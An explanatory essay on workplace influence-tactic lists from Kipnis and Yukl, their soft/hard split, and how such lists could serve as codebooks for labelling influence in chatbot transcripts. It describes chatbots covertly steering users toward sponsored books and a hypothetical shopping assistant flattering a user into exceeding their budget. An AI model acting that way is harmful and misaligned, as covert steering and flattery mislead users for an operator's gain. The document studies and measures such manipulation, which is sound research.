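# Workplace influence tactics and the soft versus hard distinction: Kipnis, Yukl and the coding of AI influence

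## What is an influence tactic, and why would a codebook for chatbots borrow from management research?

An influence tactic is a type of behaviour that someone uses on purpose to change what another person thinks or does. Examples include reasoned argument, flattery, offers of favours, appeals to the rules and threats. Organizational psychologists have compiled lists of such tactics since about 1980, largely by asking people at work how they and their colleagues get their way. Many of them also sort the tactics into soft ones, which in theory leave the other person free to refuse, and hard ones, which narrow that freedom. Researchers who study chatbots now have a similar task, because they need to name and sort the ways a language model recommends, reassures or warns in their transcripts.

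Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant for a rain jacket for a walking holiday and mentions a budget of £120. The assistant replies that the user clearly knows outdoor gear and will therefore appreciate the seams on a £180 model, and that it can add the jacket to the basket now. A researcher who has to label this reply can easily apply one label, because the reply opens with praise and moves on to a request, which management researchers call ingratiation.

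Whether the reply is manipulative is a separate question, because it depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the seams really are better, whether the brand pays the assistant's operator for each sale, and whether the operator told the model to flatter everybody. A coder names the tactic from the wording alone, so these facts don't affect the name.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people picked an e-book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine put the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. The team then labelled the chatbots' book descriptions for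 eleven strategies, such as superlatives, appeals to popularity and claims that a book suited this particular reader. They used the same labels for sponsored and unsponsored books, so the evidence of steering was the difference between the two groups rather than any single glowing description. Superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books.

Other schemes use a single label both to name a tactic and to judge it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a chat interface that flags messages from a manipulative bot, and its list of 17 "manipulative tactics" includes flattery. The list comes from PUPPET, a taxonomy that Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) developed in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They ask first whether a piece of influence is manipulation and only then whether it is wrong, since a hidden aim can also benefit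 the user. A combined label may be good enough for a tool that warns people about a bot already known to manipulate. In research on ordinary transcripts, however, it builds the conclusion into the data, because every compliment that a coder takes for flattery is counted as manipulation.

### Source, target, direction and outcome

The workplace literature has a settled vocabulary for the naming task. Much of it appears in Yukl's textbook chapter *Power and Influence in Leadership*; Gary Yukl leads one of the two main lines of research on these tactics, and David Kipnis began the other. The person or system that tries to influence someone is the source, and the person on the receiving end is the target. (Management researchers write "agent" for the source, a word that now invites confusion with AI agents.)

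Suppose Priya, who works in sales, wants Tom to rebuild the quarterly forecast by Friday. Before asking, she tells him that nobody in the building makes a cleaner spreadsheet. Priya is the source, Tom is the target, and the tactic is ingratiation. The direction of influence is downward if Tom reports to Priya, lateral if they are peers, and upward if Tom is her boss. Direction matters because, according to Yukl, praise is more credible from someone of higher status, and a compliment to a boss is more likely to look insincere.

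A chatbot fits none of these directions well, since it is not the user's manager or colleague. Ansari and Wiltshire (2021), in *Influence Strategies/Tactics in the Workplace*, mention a fourth direction, outward to customers, which is the closest match for the shopping assistant. But the best-known lists came from research on the other three.

Tom can respond to Priya's request in three ways. He shows commitment if he works hard at the task, for example by finding and correcting an error in last quarter's data without being asked. He shows compliance if he changes the figures she mentioned and sends the file back unchecked. He shows resistance if he opposes the request, even if he never says no. *Power and Influence in Leadership* includes delaying, making excuses, appealing to higher management and pretending to comply among the forms of resistance.

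These outcomes mainly measure how well the attempt worked for the source. Commitment is usually the best result for a difficult task, compliance is often enough for a routine one, and resistance normally counts as failure, although Yukl notes that it can save a source from a serious mistake. The scale does not record how the source won the target over. Tom might work all weekend because Priya told him the board was waiting for the forecast, when she knew it had cancelled its meeting. His commitment would be real even though she got it by lying.

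Something similar happened in the book experiments, where Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their chosen book or trade it for a dollar. Those steered by a chatbot kept theirs about as often as anyone else, which the researchers read as genuine conviction. After the researchers explained the steering, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. Most people still stood by their choice, but for some it had depended on not knowing they had been steered.

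The workplace definition of a tactic requires the source to act intentionally, which is harder to assume of a language model than of Priya. A coder can avoid this problem by asking what outcome a passage promotes, such as a purchase, without judging the model's inner states. Sometimes the purpose is also recorded elsewhere, as in the instructions that Salvi and colleagues gave their chatbots.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

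The vocabulary for the judging task is less settled, so these are working definitions. Persuasion is influence through communication that leaves the target free to decline. Coercion is influence by threats or force that leave the target no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is influence that is neither honest persuasion nor outright coercion, and scholars disagree about what sets it apart.

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, show how hard it can be to classify influence with the example of a friend who gets you to the pub, though you can't afford it, by implying that you would be a bad friend if you stayed at home. This could be skilful persuasion, manipulation through guilt, or even coercion if you felt you had no choice. They describe a common view that places the three on a continuum, with manipulation in the middle. Akbulut, Elasmar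 and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, instead define manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that gets around the target's capacity to reason. Its opposite is "rational persuasion", which relies on evidence and open goals.

Philosophers have proposed several tests for manipulation. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats it as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they should not. The paper argues that this account fails. Rival accounts define manipulation as hidden influence or as influence that bypasses reason, and some writers also include pressure that falls short of coercion.

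The choice of test affects whether the rain jacket reply counts as manipulative. On the trickery account, the answer depends on whether the people behind the assistant think the praise and the recommendation are deserved. If the test is whether the influence is hidden, an undisclosed commission counts against the reply, and the compliment may not matter. If the test is pressure, the reply probably passes, since one offer to fill a basket is hardly pressure. A coder who has to label the reply "manipulative" or "not manipulative" is choosing among these theories, even if the coding instructions don't mention them.

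Examples don't settle what counts as manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways to get someone to do what you want, such as doing them a small favour first so that they feel obliged. According to the entry, each could reasonably count as manipulation, though not everyone will agree about every one.

### What a codebook asks of a category

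A codebook is a set of written categories and rules that people or models use to label passages of text. Each category has a name and a definition, usually with notes on what to include and leave out. The rules specify which unit gets a label, such as a sentence or a whole reply. Coders can recognise a good category in the text and agree on it when they work separately.

Building a codebook takes several rounds. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), a study of how people and a chatbot express empathy, the researchers started with tactics from earlier literature. Three raters tried them out, met regularly to merge categories and clarify the criteria, and added tactics that the first draft had missed, ending with ten. The raters then labelled 100 responses, containing 787 sentences, to measure how well they agreed.

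Raw percentages exaggerate agreement when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 chatbot replies, each marks 10 of them as ingratiation, and they give the same answer on 90. That looks good. But two coders who scattered their 10 marks at random would still agree on about 82, mostly on replies that neither had marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

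κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works for more than two coders, and the three raters in the empathy study averaged 0.78 on it. Salvi and colleagues reached a mean kappa of 0.87 for their eleven strategies. Their lowest kappa, 0.67, was for "understated description", where a coder has to decide how little effort a description shows.

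Coders can agree much less often when a category requires a judgement. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a language model to find eight "manipulative cues" in chatbot replies. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the model was right 94.8% of the time. On a second set with many borderline cases, it matched lay raters' labels only 57.3% of the time. When experts labelled a small sample of those hard cases, their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with the lay raters, which is no better than chance. The researchers say the cues are open to interpretation and lack precise linguistic markers. The definitions probably contribute too. An appeal to fear, for instance, counts as a cue only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so a coder has to know how great the danger is before labelling the reply.

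### What factor analysis does

The workplace lists rest on questionnaires, and researchers check questionnaires with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. Imagine that several hundred employees rate how often their manager does four things. People who report a lot of praise before requests also tend to report unusual friendliness before requests, and people who report constant checking tend to report threats. Knowing about the praise tells you little about the threats. Factor analysis condenses this pattern into two factors and gives each item a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely the two go together. With made-up figures, the result might look like this:

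| Item: "My manager…" | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| praises me before asking for something | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| is especially friendly before asking | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| keeps checking whether I have done it | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| threatens consequences if I don't | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The loadings reproduce the correlations in the answers. If the factors are uncorrelated, the first two items should correlate at about 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, and the first and last at only 0.04. The researcher then has to name the factors, and "ingratiation" and "pressure" would be sensible choices here. An exploratory analysis lets the groups emerge from the answers, while a confirmatory one starts from a proposed grouping and tests how well it fits. Kipnis and his colleagues used the method to reduce a 58-item questionnaire to eight dimensions, as Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Influence Tactics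 Matter?*

This research is useful for a codebook because it gives evidence that people can tell one kind of behaviour from another. But the groups reflect only which answers go together, so praise and friendliness would fall in the same group whether or not the managers were sincere.

### The appeal of a ready-made list

Workplace lists of influence tactics give a head start to anyone writing a codebook for chatbot transcripts, which many teams write from scratch. The lists have four decades of research behind them. Yukl's version defines each of its eleven tactics in one sentence, and his questionnaire has been through repeated statistical tests. AI researchers have begun to borrow from this work. Deaconu and colleagues turned eight of the tactics into prompt templates, with questionnaire items as the requirements for each template, to test whether pressure or flattery changes the code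 that language models write. Their study applies the tactics to a human influencing a model, while a codebook for chatbot influence would need to apply the same categories to a model influencing a human.

Choosing a list also means a team doesn't have to collect every tactic that anyone has named. Ansari and Wiltshire count 26 that researchers often cite. One of them is "manipulation", which doesn't help a coder who is trying to work out what manipulation is.

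The split into soft and hard tactics is the greatest attraction because it seems to let a coder label a tactic, look up its side, and read off whether the influence was acceptable. But *Power and Influence in Leadership* warns that a source can use any of the tactics unethically. Ingratiation counts as soft, so this method would approve the jacket reply without anyone asking about commissions. It would also condemn a bank's chatbot that keeps reminding a customer to freeze a stolen card, because pressure counts as hard. Despite these two examples, the distinction may still work well across thousands of transcripts. Research needs to test whether the soft and hard groups exist in the data, whether coders can apply them to a chatbot's words, and whether the line between them falls anywhere near the line between legitimate influence and manipulation.

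## How did Kipnis and his colleagues arrive at their list?

David Kipnis's first scheme for sorting influence tactics had only two categories. In 1978 he and Ian Wilkinson asked 67 part-time graduate business students to describe real incidents in which one person had used power on another. They divided the tactics into strong ones, such as threats, withheld payments and deceit, and weak ones, such as negotiation, logical argument and simply asking. *Personality and Situation Effects on Interpersonal Influence Tactic Selection* (Guglielmo, 1996) reports that 63% of the respondents tried a weak tactic first, and that people tended to move to a strong one if it failed. Because the researchers chose the two categories themselves, the study couldn't show whether people who threaten also tend to deceive.

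Kipnis, Wilkinson and Stuart Schmidt wanted to get past "anecdotal evidence or armchair speculations" about power, as quoted in Mullaney's *Leader Influence Behavior from the Target's Perspective* (2011). They also wanted to cover influence on peers and bosses, because earlier researchers had mostly looked at how leaders influence subordinates. Yukl and others later built on their study, *Intraorganizational Influence Tactics* (1980).

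### From 165 accounts to eight dimensions

The three researchers first asked 165 graduate business students to describe a time when they had successfully influenced a boss, a peer or a subordinate at work. The researchers found 370 separate tactics in the accounts and sorted them into 14 categories. These categories cut across the existing theories of power in what they called "a bewildering combination", so they decided to base the grouping on a larger set of answers.

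They turned the tactics into a questionnaire with 58 items and gave it to 754 part-time graduate business students at two universities. A third of the students rated, on a five-point scale, how often they used each tactic on their boss. Another third answered about their peers, and the rest about their subordinates. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which produced eight dimensions.

*Multidimensionality of Power Use in Organizations and Its Correlates* (Dong, 1992) reprints 33 of the 58 items under the eight dimension names. The examples in this table paraphrase some of those 33.

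| Tactic | What the source does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | Gives orders, makes demands or sets deadlines | Bawling the target out |
| Ingratiation | Makes the target feel important or well disposed before asking | Telling the target that nobody else has the talent for the job |
| Rationality | Gives reasons, information or a plan | Writing a detailed plan to justify an idea |
| Sanctions | Uses pay, appraisals or promotion as a reward or punishment | Threatening a bad performance evaluation |
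| Exchange | Offers something in return, or recalls past favours | Offering to work late if the target agrees |
| Upward appeal | Brings in people higher up | Filing a report about the target with a superior |
| Blocking | Stops cooperating, or threatens to | Working slowly until the target gives in |
| Coalitions | Gathers support from colleagues or subordinates | Getting co-workers to back the request |

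Priya's compliment to Tom about his spreadsheets would fit the ingratiation item almost exactly. Other scales are harder to use in a codebook because they are so broad. Assertiveness includes both shouting at someone and setting a deadline, which few readers of a transcript would want to label the same way. Sanctions includes both promising and withholding a pay rise, while promising help comes under exchange. The two pay rise items probably ended up on one scale because managers who can withhold a pay rise can also promise one, so the same people report both, even though a promise and a threat are different acts.

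The eight scales were fairly independent. Guglielmo gives correlations between them of −0.03 to 0.36, so even the most closely related pair shared about 13% of their variation (0.36 squared).

However, not every dimension appeared for every kind of target. According to Guglielmo, exchange, blocking and upward appeal emerged as factors only in the answers about bosses, and coalitions only in the answers about subordinates. Blocking makes sense as a tactic against a boss, since an employee can't cut the boss's pay but can slow down the work. The list of eight therefore combines tactics used on different kinds of target.

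### Which tactics people use on whom

The eight-dimension study found that people used the tactics differently depending on the direction of influence. Kipnis and Schmidt's follow-up survey of 360 managers in the United States, England and Australia, published in 1983, shows the pattern more concretely. They used the Profile of Organizational Influence Strategies (POIS), a questionnaire they had built from the earlier scales. They renamed rationality "reason", exchange "bargaining", and upward appeal "higher authority".

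When the managers wanted something from a superior, the four tactics they used most were reason, coalition, ingratiation and bargaining. With subordinates, they were reason, assertiveness, ingratiation and coalition, so assertiveness replaced bargaining when the managers had authority over the target. The order of preference was the same in all three countries.

Dong cautions that a different group of people answered for each direction in the 1980 comparison, so a difference between directions could reflect the people in each group instead. With about 250 people per group, individual habits should largely average out, unless the groups differed systematically. Still, when Yukl and Cecilia Falbe repeated the comparison in 1990, they confirmed only some of the differences. They found that people used rational persuasion about equally in every direction.

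### What happened to the lies?

Deceit was one of the strong tactics in the 1978 study, so some of those 67 students evidently described it. It is much harder to find in the list of eight, where none of the 33 items Dong reprints involves lying, distorting information or pretending to let the target decide.

The questionnaire had another 25 items, and some of these may well have described covert behaviour. Miriam Erez and Yeshayahu Rim gave the same 58 items to 125 managers in Israel and in 1982 reported six factors, one of which they called "clandestine". This is weak evidence, because they didn't define the factor or give examples of it, and Guglielmo points out that 125 people are too few for a factor analysis of 58 items. It doesn't show whether the deceptive items in the American study ended up in one of the eight scales or were dropped.

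In either case, none of the eight names refers to deception, so a team that borrows the names for its codebook will have no category for it. Deception can also be counted as another tactic. One rationality item is about whether the respondent explained the reasons for the request, and those reasons don't have to be true. Priya could therefore truthfully answer yes after lying to Tom about the board meeting.

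### The limits of people's own accounts

The researchers' method may also have kept some tactics out. They asked people how they themselves had got their way, and someone who had misled a colleague would probably choose a more flattering example. Guglielmo raises this possibility after comparing the study with one from 1979, in which Robert Allen and colleagues interviewed 87 managers in the electronics industry, 30 of them chief executives. Allen's team asked about any political tactic the managers knew of, whoever had used it. The managers' answers overlapped a good deal with Kipnis's eight tactics, but they also included blaming others, which people may not like to admit.

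The comparison isn't a clean test, because Allen's team asked specifically about office politics, which invites less flattering answers, and many of their managers held much more senior jobs than the students did. In 1982, by contrast, Warren Schilit and Edwin Locke reported interviews with 83 employees about how they had influenced their bosses, and with 70 managers about how subordinates had influenced them. Guglielmo considers the 19 methods they found similar to the eight dimensions, with a few additions such as using the organization's rules. Asking targets as well as sources therefore gave much the same picture of everyday influence. But targets can only describe what they noticed, so their accounts are a weak check on successful deception.

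The 165 original accounts also all described successes, so a threat that made the target more resistant, or flattery that the target saw through, would have been excluded. This matters less for a list of what people do than for claims about what works, which need a measure of results that doesn't come from the person using the tactic.

### Shotguns, Tacticians, Ingratiators and Bystanders

In *Upward-Influence Styles*, Kipnis and Schmidt (1988) looked for such measures in performance ratings and pay. They reasoned that people rarely rely on one tactic, so they studied combinations. They used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores instead of grouping questionnaire items.

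They applied it to three samples, each of which filled in six POIS scales about how they influenced the person or board above them:

- 59 production and clerical workers. Their supervisors, who were attending leadership training, had each picked one effective and one ineffective subordinate.
- 113 part-time MBA students in junior management jobs, whom the paper calls supervisors. Their own bosses rated them by post.
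- 108 chief executives of hospitals with up to 300 beds, out of 1,200 whom the researchers had contacted. All but two were men.

Four styles emerged. Shotguns scored high on all six tactics, especially assertiveness. Ingratiators scored high on friendliness, the new name for ingratiation, and about average on the rest. Tacticians stood out for their use of reason. Bystanders reported little influence of any kind and made up 30% to 40% of each sample. The first three styles roughly match the hard, soft and rational groups that Kipnis and Schmidt sorted the tactics into in 1985.

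In the table below, ratings are totals out of 42, and salaries are averages adjusted for hospital size and the executive's years in the job.

| Style | Male workers' rating | Female workers' rating | Male supervisors' rating | Female supervisors' rating | Executives' salary | Executives' job tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shotgun | 24.0 | 32.3 | 30.1 | 32.1 | $57,000 | 44.5 |
| Ingratiator | 29.4 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 35.9 | $57,200 | 37.6 |
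| Bystander | 30.1 | 30.2 | 34.7 | 36.2 | $60,000 | 35.3 |
| Tactician | 32.7 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 33.3 | $65,100 | 32.0 |

Among men, Tacticians got the best ratings in both samples and Shotguns the worst. Among women, Ingratiators got the best ratings in the first sample, and Bystanders and Ingratiators did in the second. Kipnis and Schmidt suggest that male bosses may expect women to be passive or agreeable, and may see a woman who argues from logic as stepping out of her role. If so, bosses judge the same tactic differently depending on who uses it, which is a problem for any scheme that gives each tactic a fixed value.

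Kipnis and Schmidt write that Shotguns of both sexes received lower ratings than everyone else, but in the first sample the female Shotguns scored slightly above the female Bystanders and Tacticians. That sample had only 22 women, divided among four styles, so a few generous or harsh supervisors could have changed the order.

The researchers had expected Shotguns to earn the least. Their average salary was the lowest, but not significantly lower than that of the Ingratiators or the Bystanders. Tacticians earned significantly more than each of the other groups, by $5,100 to $8,100 a year. Influence style accounted for 7% of the variation in salaries, on top of the 44% explained by hospital size and experience.

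Kipnis and Schmidt connect the higher pay with an emphasis on logic and reason, but the best-paid executives, the Tacticians, may simply have been those who seldom needed to press their boards. Only 15 executives were Tacticians, and they averaged 18.9 on reason, against 18.0 for the Ingratiators. They differed far more in friendliness, averaging 9.1 against 17.1 for the whole sample, and they scored lower than the Bystanders on every tactic except reason. Among male workers and supervisors, by contrast, Tacticians scored above average on friendliness.

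The stress results came from a second questionnaire, which 87 of the executives returned eight months later. Shotguns reported the most job tension and psychological symptoms, such as anxiety and irritability, and Tacticians reported the least of both. Physical symptoms followed a similar pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Kipnis and Schmidt warn that these findings don't show that a style causes good or bad results, and that people may instead adopt a style in response to success or failure. Their background data make this plausible. Tacticians among the workers had the most skilled jobs, and Tactician executives ran hospitals with an average of 178 doctors, compared with 71 for Bystanders. An expert whom the boss already trusts can succeed by just giving reasons. Shotguns in the first two samples wanted more than anyone else, both for themselves and for their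 ideas. Someone whose boss keeps refusing may try every available tactic and become tense in the process.

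## Which tactics are on Yukl's list, and how is one told from another?

Gary Yukl's list grew out of an attempt to repeat the Kipnis study. In 1990 Yukl and Cecilia Falbe surveyed people who had tried to influence a boss, peer or subordinate at work, and people whom others had tried to influence. They added kinds of behaviour that writers on leadership and power had described but that had no separate scale in Kipnis's questionnaire. Mullaney names four of these additions: consultation, inspirational appeals, personal appeals and legitimating.

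The other tactics came from Kipnis, though only six of his eight carried over. Wisecarver, Schneider and colleagues (2011) reviewed the research for the US Army in *Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities for Military Leader Influence* and report that it supported every dimension except sanctions and blocking. Adding the four new tactics to these six would make ten, but in 1992 Yukl and his colleagues merged upward appeal into coalition, which left nine. The 1990 study covered only eight tactics, so some of the four were probably added between 1990 and 1992. Falbe and Yukl (1992), in *Consequences for Managers of Using Single Influence Tactics and Combinations of Tactics*, sorted targets' accounts of influence attempts into the nine.

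Kipnis's list put promising a pay rise and withholding one in the same category, sanctions. Yukl's list solved this problem, one of several with Kipnis's list, by dropping that category. It counts the promise as exchange and a threat to withhold the rise as pressure.

Gibson and Chavez (2017) explain in *Learning How to Influence Others* that early researchers didn't separate the last two tactics, apprising and collaboration, from rational persuasion and exchange, respectively. In *Assessing the construct validity and utility of two new influence tactics*, Yukl, Chavez and Seifert (2005) tested the two tactics with a survey, a set of incidents and a laboratory experiment. A confirmatory factor analysis of the survey answers separated both from the nine older tactics. In 2008 the same three researchers published a questionnaire that covers all eleven.

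Because of this splitting, two studies can use the same name for different things. An argument that a project would help the target's career probably counted as rational persuasion in 1992 but would count as apprising now.

### The eleven tactics

This table paraphrases Yukl's definitions from *Power and Influence in Leadership*. In each example, Priya is trying to get Tom to rebuild the quarterly forecast by Friday.

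| Tactic | What the source does | What Priya might say |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Uses facts and logic to show that a request is workable and serves an important objective | "The old forecast was 12% out last quarter, and we order stock from it." |
| Apprising | Explains how the target would gain personally or in their career | "The finance director reads these, so it could get you noticed." |
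| Inspirational appeals | Appeals to the target's values and ideals, or tries to stir their emotions | "Let's build the first forecast this company can be proud of." |
| Consultation | Invites the target to improve a proposal or help plan the work | "We need a new forecast by Friday. How would you go about it?" |
| Collaboration | Offers help or resources if the target agrees | "If you take it on, I'll pull all the sales data for you." |
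| Ingratiation | Praises the target, or expresses confidence in them, before or during the request | "You're the only person I'd trust with something this fiddly." |
| Personal appeals | Asks out of friendship, or asks for a favour before saying what it is | "Can you do me a favour, as a friend?" |
| Exchange | Offers an incentive, or a favour now or later, in return | "Do this and I'll take your client calls next week." |
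| Coalition | Gets other people to help persuade the target, or cites their support | "Sam and Leila both think we need a new one. Ask them." |
| Legitimating | Points to rules, policies, contracts or precedent to show that the request is proper | "Under the planning policy, sales can ask for a revision every quarter." |
| Pressure | Makes demands or threats, or keeps checking and reminding | "That's the third time I've asked. Is it done yet?" |

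Priya could also just ask Tom to rebuild the forecast. Yukl calls this a simple request, and it often works when the task is clearly part of the target's job and the target knows how to do it. A codebook needs a label for it, because otherwise coders will look for a tactic in every message. Coders also need to be able to give one message several labels, since people often combine tactics. For example, a colleague whom Priya brings to the meeting is a coalition partner, but will probably argue or plead as well.

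Some categories are narrower or wider than their names suggest. Consultation covers only how to do something, as when Priya has already decided that there will be a forecast and asks Tom how he would go about it. Yukl distinguishes this from the leadership style of the same name, in which people also help choose the goal. Rational persuasion ranges from a bare assertion to a detailed proposal with documents attached. Yukl calls these weak and strong forms and reports that the strong ones work much better, but both count as rational persuasion.

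### Where coders are likely to disagree

Gibson and Chavez have taught the eleven tactics to business students for years. Their students say they understand the definitions, then struggle to apply them in exams and essays. Gibson and Chavez therefore wrote a training module with 68 practice items, an answer key and warnings about the tactics that students mix up. They don't report how often students choose the wrong answer, but the warnings are a good guide to where coders will have trouble. Carolyn Chavez was also one of the three researchers who tested the list in 2005 and 2008.

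Rational persuasion and apprising both rely on facts and logic, so a coder distinguishes them by whether the source describes a benefit to the organization or its objectives (rational persuasion) or to the target (apprising). Gibson and Chavez illustrate this with new financial software. Someone who cites a study in which firms with the upgrade became 47% more efficient is using rational persuasion. Someone who tells the target, Sarah, that people who master the software are 28% more likely to win promotion is apprising her. An argument that mentions both kinds of benefit gets both labels.

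This rule is harder to use outside an organization. A shopper and a shop's chatbot don't share an employer, and almost any fact about a waterproof jacket describes a benefit to the shopper. Coders who applied the rule strictly would find a lot of apprising and hardly any rational persuasion. A team that wants to distinguish the two tactics would have to redefine them.

**Apprising and exchange** differ in who supplies the benefit. If Priya tells Tom the forecast could get him noticed, she is apprising him, because the benefit would come from other people. If she offers to recommend him for promotion, she is proposing an exchange. "This could get you promoted" is a prediction when a peer says it, but it may be an offer when it comes from the boss who decides on promotions, and Yukl counts implicit offers as exchange. A coder therefore needs to know what the source controls. When a shop's chatbot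 mentions a 10% discount, the coder also has to decide whether the source is the model or the shop.

**Exchange** and **collaboration** both involve an offer to do something for the target. For Yukl, exchange makes agreeing more rewarding, while collaboration makes the task easier or cheaper to carry out. Priya's offer to take Tom's client calls next week is exchange, because he will have finished the forecast by then. If she offered to take them this week so that he had time to work on it, that would be collaboration. In Gibson and Chavez's version of the rule, exchange offers something unrelated to the task, while collaboration directly helps the target complete it.

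The two versions usually agree, but they may differ on one practice item, in which a person offers to share the benefits of a project with anyone who helps. Gibson and Chavez code this as collaboration. Under Yukl's rule it looks more like exchange, since the offer makes the work more rewarding but no easier. Past favours can also be hard to code. Wisecarver and colleagues treat calling in a past favour as exchange in reverse, but Yukl recommends reminding people of past favours as a way to draw on friendship, which is closer to a personal appeal.

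**Legitimating and coalition.** In Yukl's definitions, legitimating rests on rules, policies, contracts or precedent, and coalition rests on people, so citing the planning policy is legitimating and citing Sam and Leila is coalition. Experts are harder to place. Gibson and Chavez reserve coalition for people inside the organization whom the target knows, so they count a famous expert's endorsement as legitimating, but Yukl says that coalition partners can be outsiders. Chatbots often cite doctors, scientists and reviewers, so a codebook would need its own rule for them, including when such a citation is simply evidence and therefore rational persuasion.

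The clearest disagreement is over how to code appeals to a boss. If Priya gets Tom's manager to speak to him, Yukl codes this as coalition, because he treats an appeal to the target's superior as one form of it. Gibson and Chavez code it as pressure, because a manager can punish Tom for refusing. Four of the ten behaviours that their answer key codes as pressure involve someone with higher authority, and one of these is merely saying that a person higher up has approved the request. Yet they code pointing to a memo from management as legitimating. Three people who know the list well could therefore give three different labels to a sentence about what the director wants. Most versions of the soft and hard split put all three tactics on the hard side, so the disagreement would affect the counts for each tactic more than the split itself.

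Yukl's pressure category includes both harder forms, such as threats, warnings and demands, and softer ones, such as persistent requests or reminders of a promise. He expects the harder forms to cause resentment and damage working relationships, and the softer ones to be more likely to gain compliance without these effects. A codebook could record the difference with a second label for severity. Without one, a bank's chatbot that keeps reminding a customer to freeze a stolen card would get the same code as one that threatens to close the account.

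Persistence also affects how many messages coders need to see at once. Yukl's definition refers to frequent checking and persistent reminders, so a single polite reminder shouldn't count. A coder who sees one message at a time can't tell whether it is the first reminder or the fifth.

Warnings also need care, because people sometimes warn each other about things they don't control. The rule that separates apprising from exchange could help here, with harm in place of benefit. "If it's late, I'll complain to your manager" is pressure, because Priya would cause the harm. "If it's late, you'll be fixing it over the weekend" is closer to apprising. Yukl allows for this kind of apprising when he describes people resisting a request by pointing out that it could turn out badly for the person making it. By the same rule, a chatbot isn't using pressure when it explains what can happen if a user stops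 taking a medicine early.

### How often people use each tactic

In *Patterns of Influence Behavior for Managers* (1993), Yukl, Youn and Falbe coded accounts of influence attempts into the nine tactics then on the list. Some accounts came from the people making the attempts and some from their targets. There were 1,094 incidents, according to Mullaney. Rational persuasion appeared in 52% of attempts to influence subordinates, 56% of attempts with peers and 74% of attempts with bosses. The highest figure for any other tactic was 22%, for pressure on subordinates.

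Managers therefore reasoned with their subordinates more than twice as often as they put pressure on them. Mullaney warns against reading too much into differences between directions, since people mostly give reasons whoever the target is. Even so, the rise from 52% to 74% is large. Yukl and Falbe found no such difference in 1990, but Yukl and Tracey did in 1992 with a larger sample.

The figures for rational persuasion would probably be somewhat lower with today's list, because apprising wasn't yet a separate category. The figures also cover only the incidents that people chose to report, which may not be typical. In the questionnaire studies of 1990 and 1992, rational persuasion, consultation, inspirational appeals and ingratiation were much more common than the other tactics. Pressure ranks higher in the 1993 incidents, perhaps because people remember being threatened better than being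 asked how they would plan a project.

If chatbot transcripts are similarly lopsided, a codebook team will face the rare-category problem that Cohen's kappa is meant to correct. In the 1993 data, a coder who never marked pressure would have been right about pressure in at least 78% of the incidents in every direction of influence. The team would need to find extra examples of the rarer tactics to test whether coders recognise them.

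Which messages a researcher samples also matters, because people tend to use different tactics at different stages. In *Power and Influence in Leadership*, Yukl describes a typical sequence that starts with a simple request or a brief reason. Praise also tends to come early. If the target resists, the source may give a fuller argument or try consultation or a personal appeal. Exchange, coalition and pressure usually come later because they require more from the source or carry more risk, and pressure and coalition are most common after a delay. A researcher who sampled only the first reply in each conversation could miss most uses of pressure.

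### What the list was not designed to catch

The eleven tactics are only one part of Yukl's wider scheme, which has three general types of tactic with different main purposes:

- Proactive tactics have an immediate task objective, such as getting someone to take on a job or support a change. All eleven belong here.
- Impression management tactics are meant to make people like the source or think well of them. Self-promotion is an example.
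- Political tactics are meant to influence an organization's decisions or to gain benefits for a person or group. Someone might get an issue onto a meeting's agenda, steer decision makers towards criteria that favour one option, or help to choose who makes the decision.

The types overlap because the same behaviour can serve more than one purpose. Yukl gives ingratiation as an example of impression management, but it is also on the proactive list. Priya's praise for Tom's spreadsheets is a proactive tactic if she then asks him for the forecast, but it is impression management if she praises them every week and asks for nothing. The regular praise may still make it easier for her to ask for something later. Chatbots often compliment users without requesting anything, so a codebook needs a rule for whether those compliments count as ingratiation.

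Gibson and Chavez add a fourth type, reactive tactics, which people use to resist someone else's influence. Yukl doesn't need a separate type for this, because he thinks most proactive tactics also work as defences. For example, Tom could use rational persuasion to explain why Friday is impossible, or legitimating to point out that the request breaks the company's rules.

Yukl writes that some political tactics involve deception, manipulation and abuse of power, but none of his eleven definitions mentions false statements. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he describes managers who edit reports selectively, slant their reading of the data or present false information. He treats this control over information as a source of power, so it never became a category that a coder could apply. Wisecarver and colleagues leave political tactics out of their review because these are aimed at an organization's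 decisions, whereas the review covers influence on individuals. A team studying chatbots could easily exclude political tactics for the same reason, and would then lose the only one of the three types in which Yukl mentions deception.

On Yukl's list, as on Kipnis's, a lie counts as the tactic it imitates, so Priya's claim about the board meeting would count as rational persuasion. Personal appeals come closest to a category for concealment, because they include asking for a favour before saying what it is. But they also include openly asking a friend for help, so you can't tell from the label whether anything was concealed.

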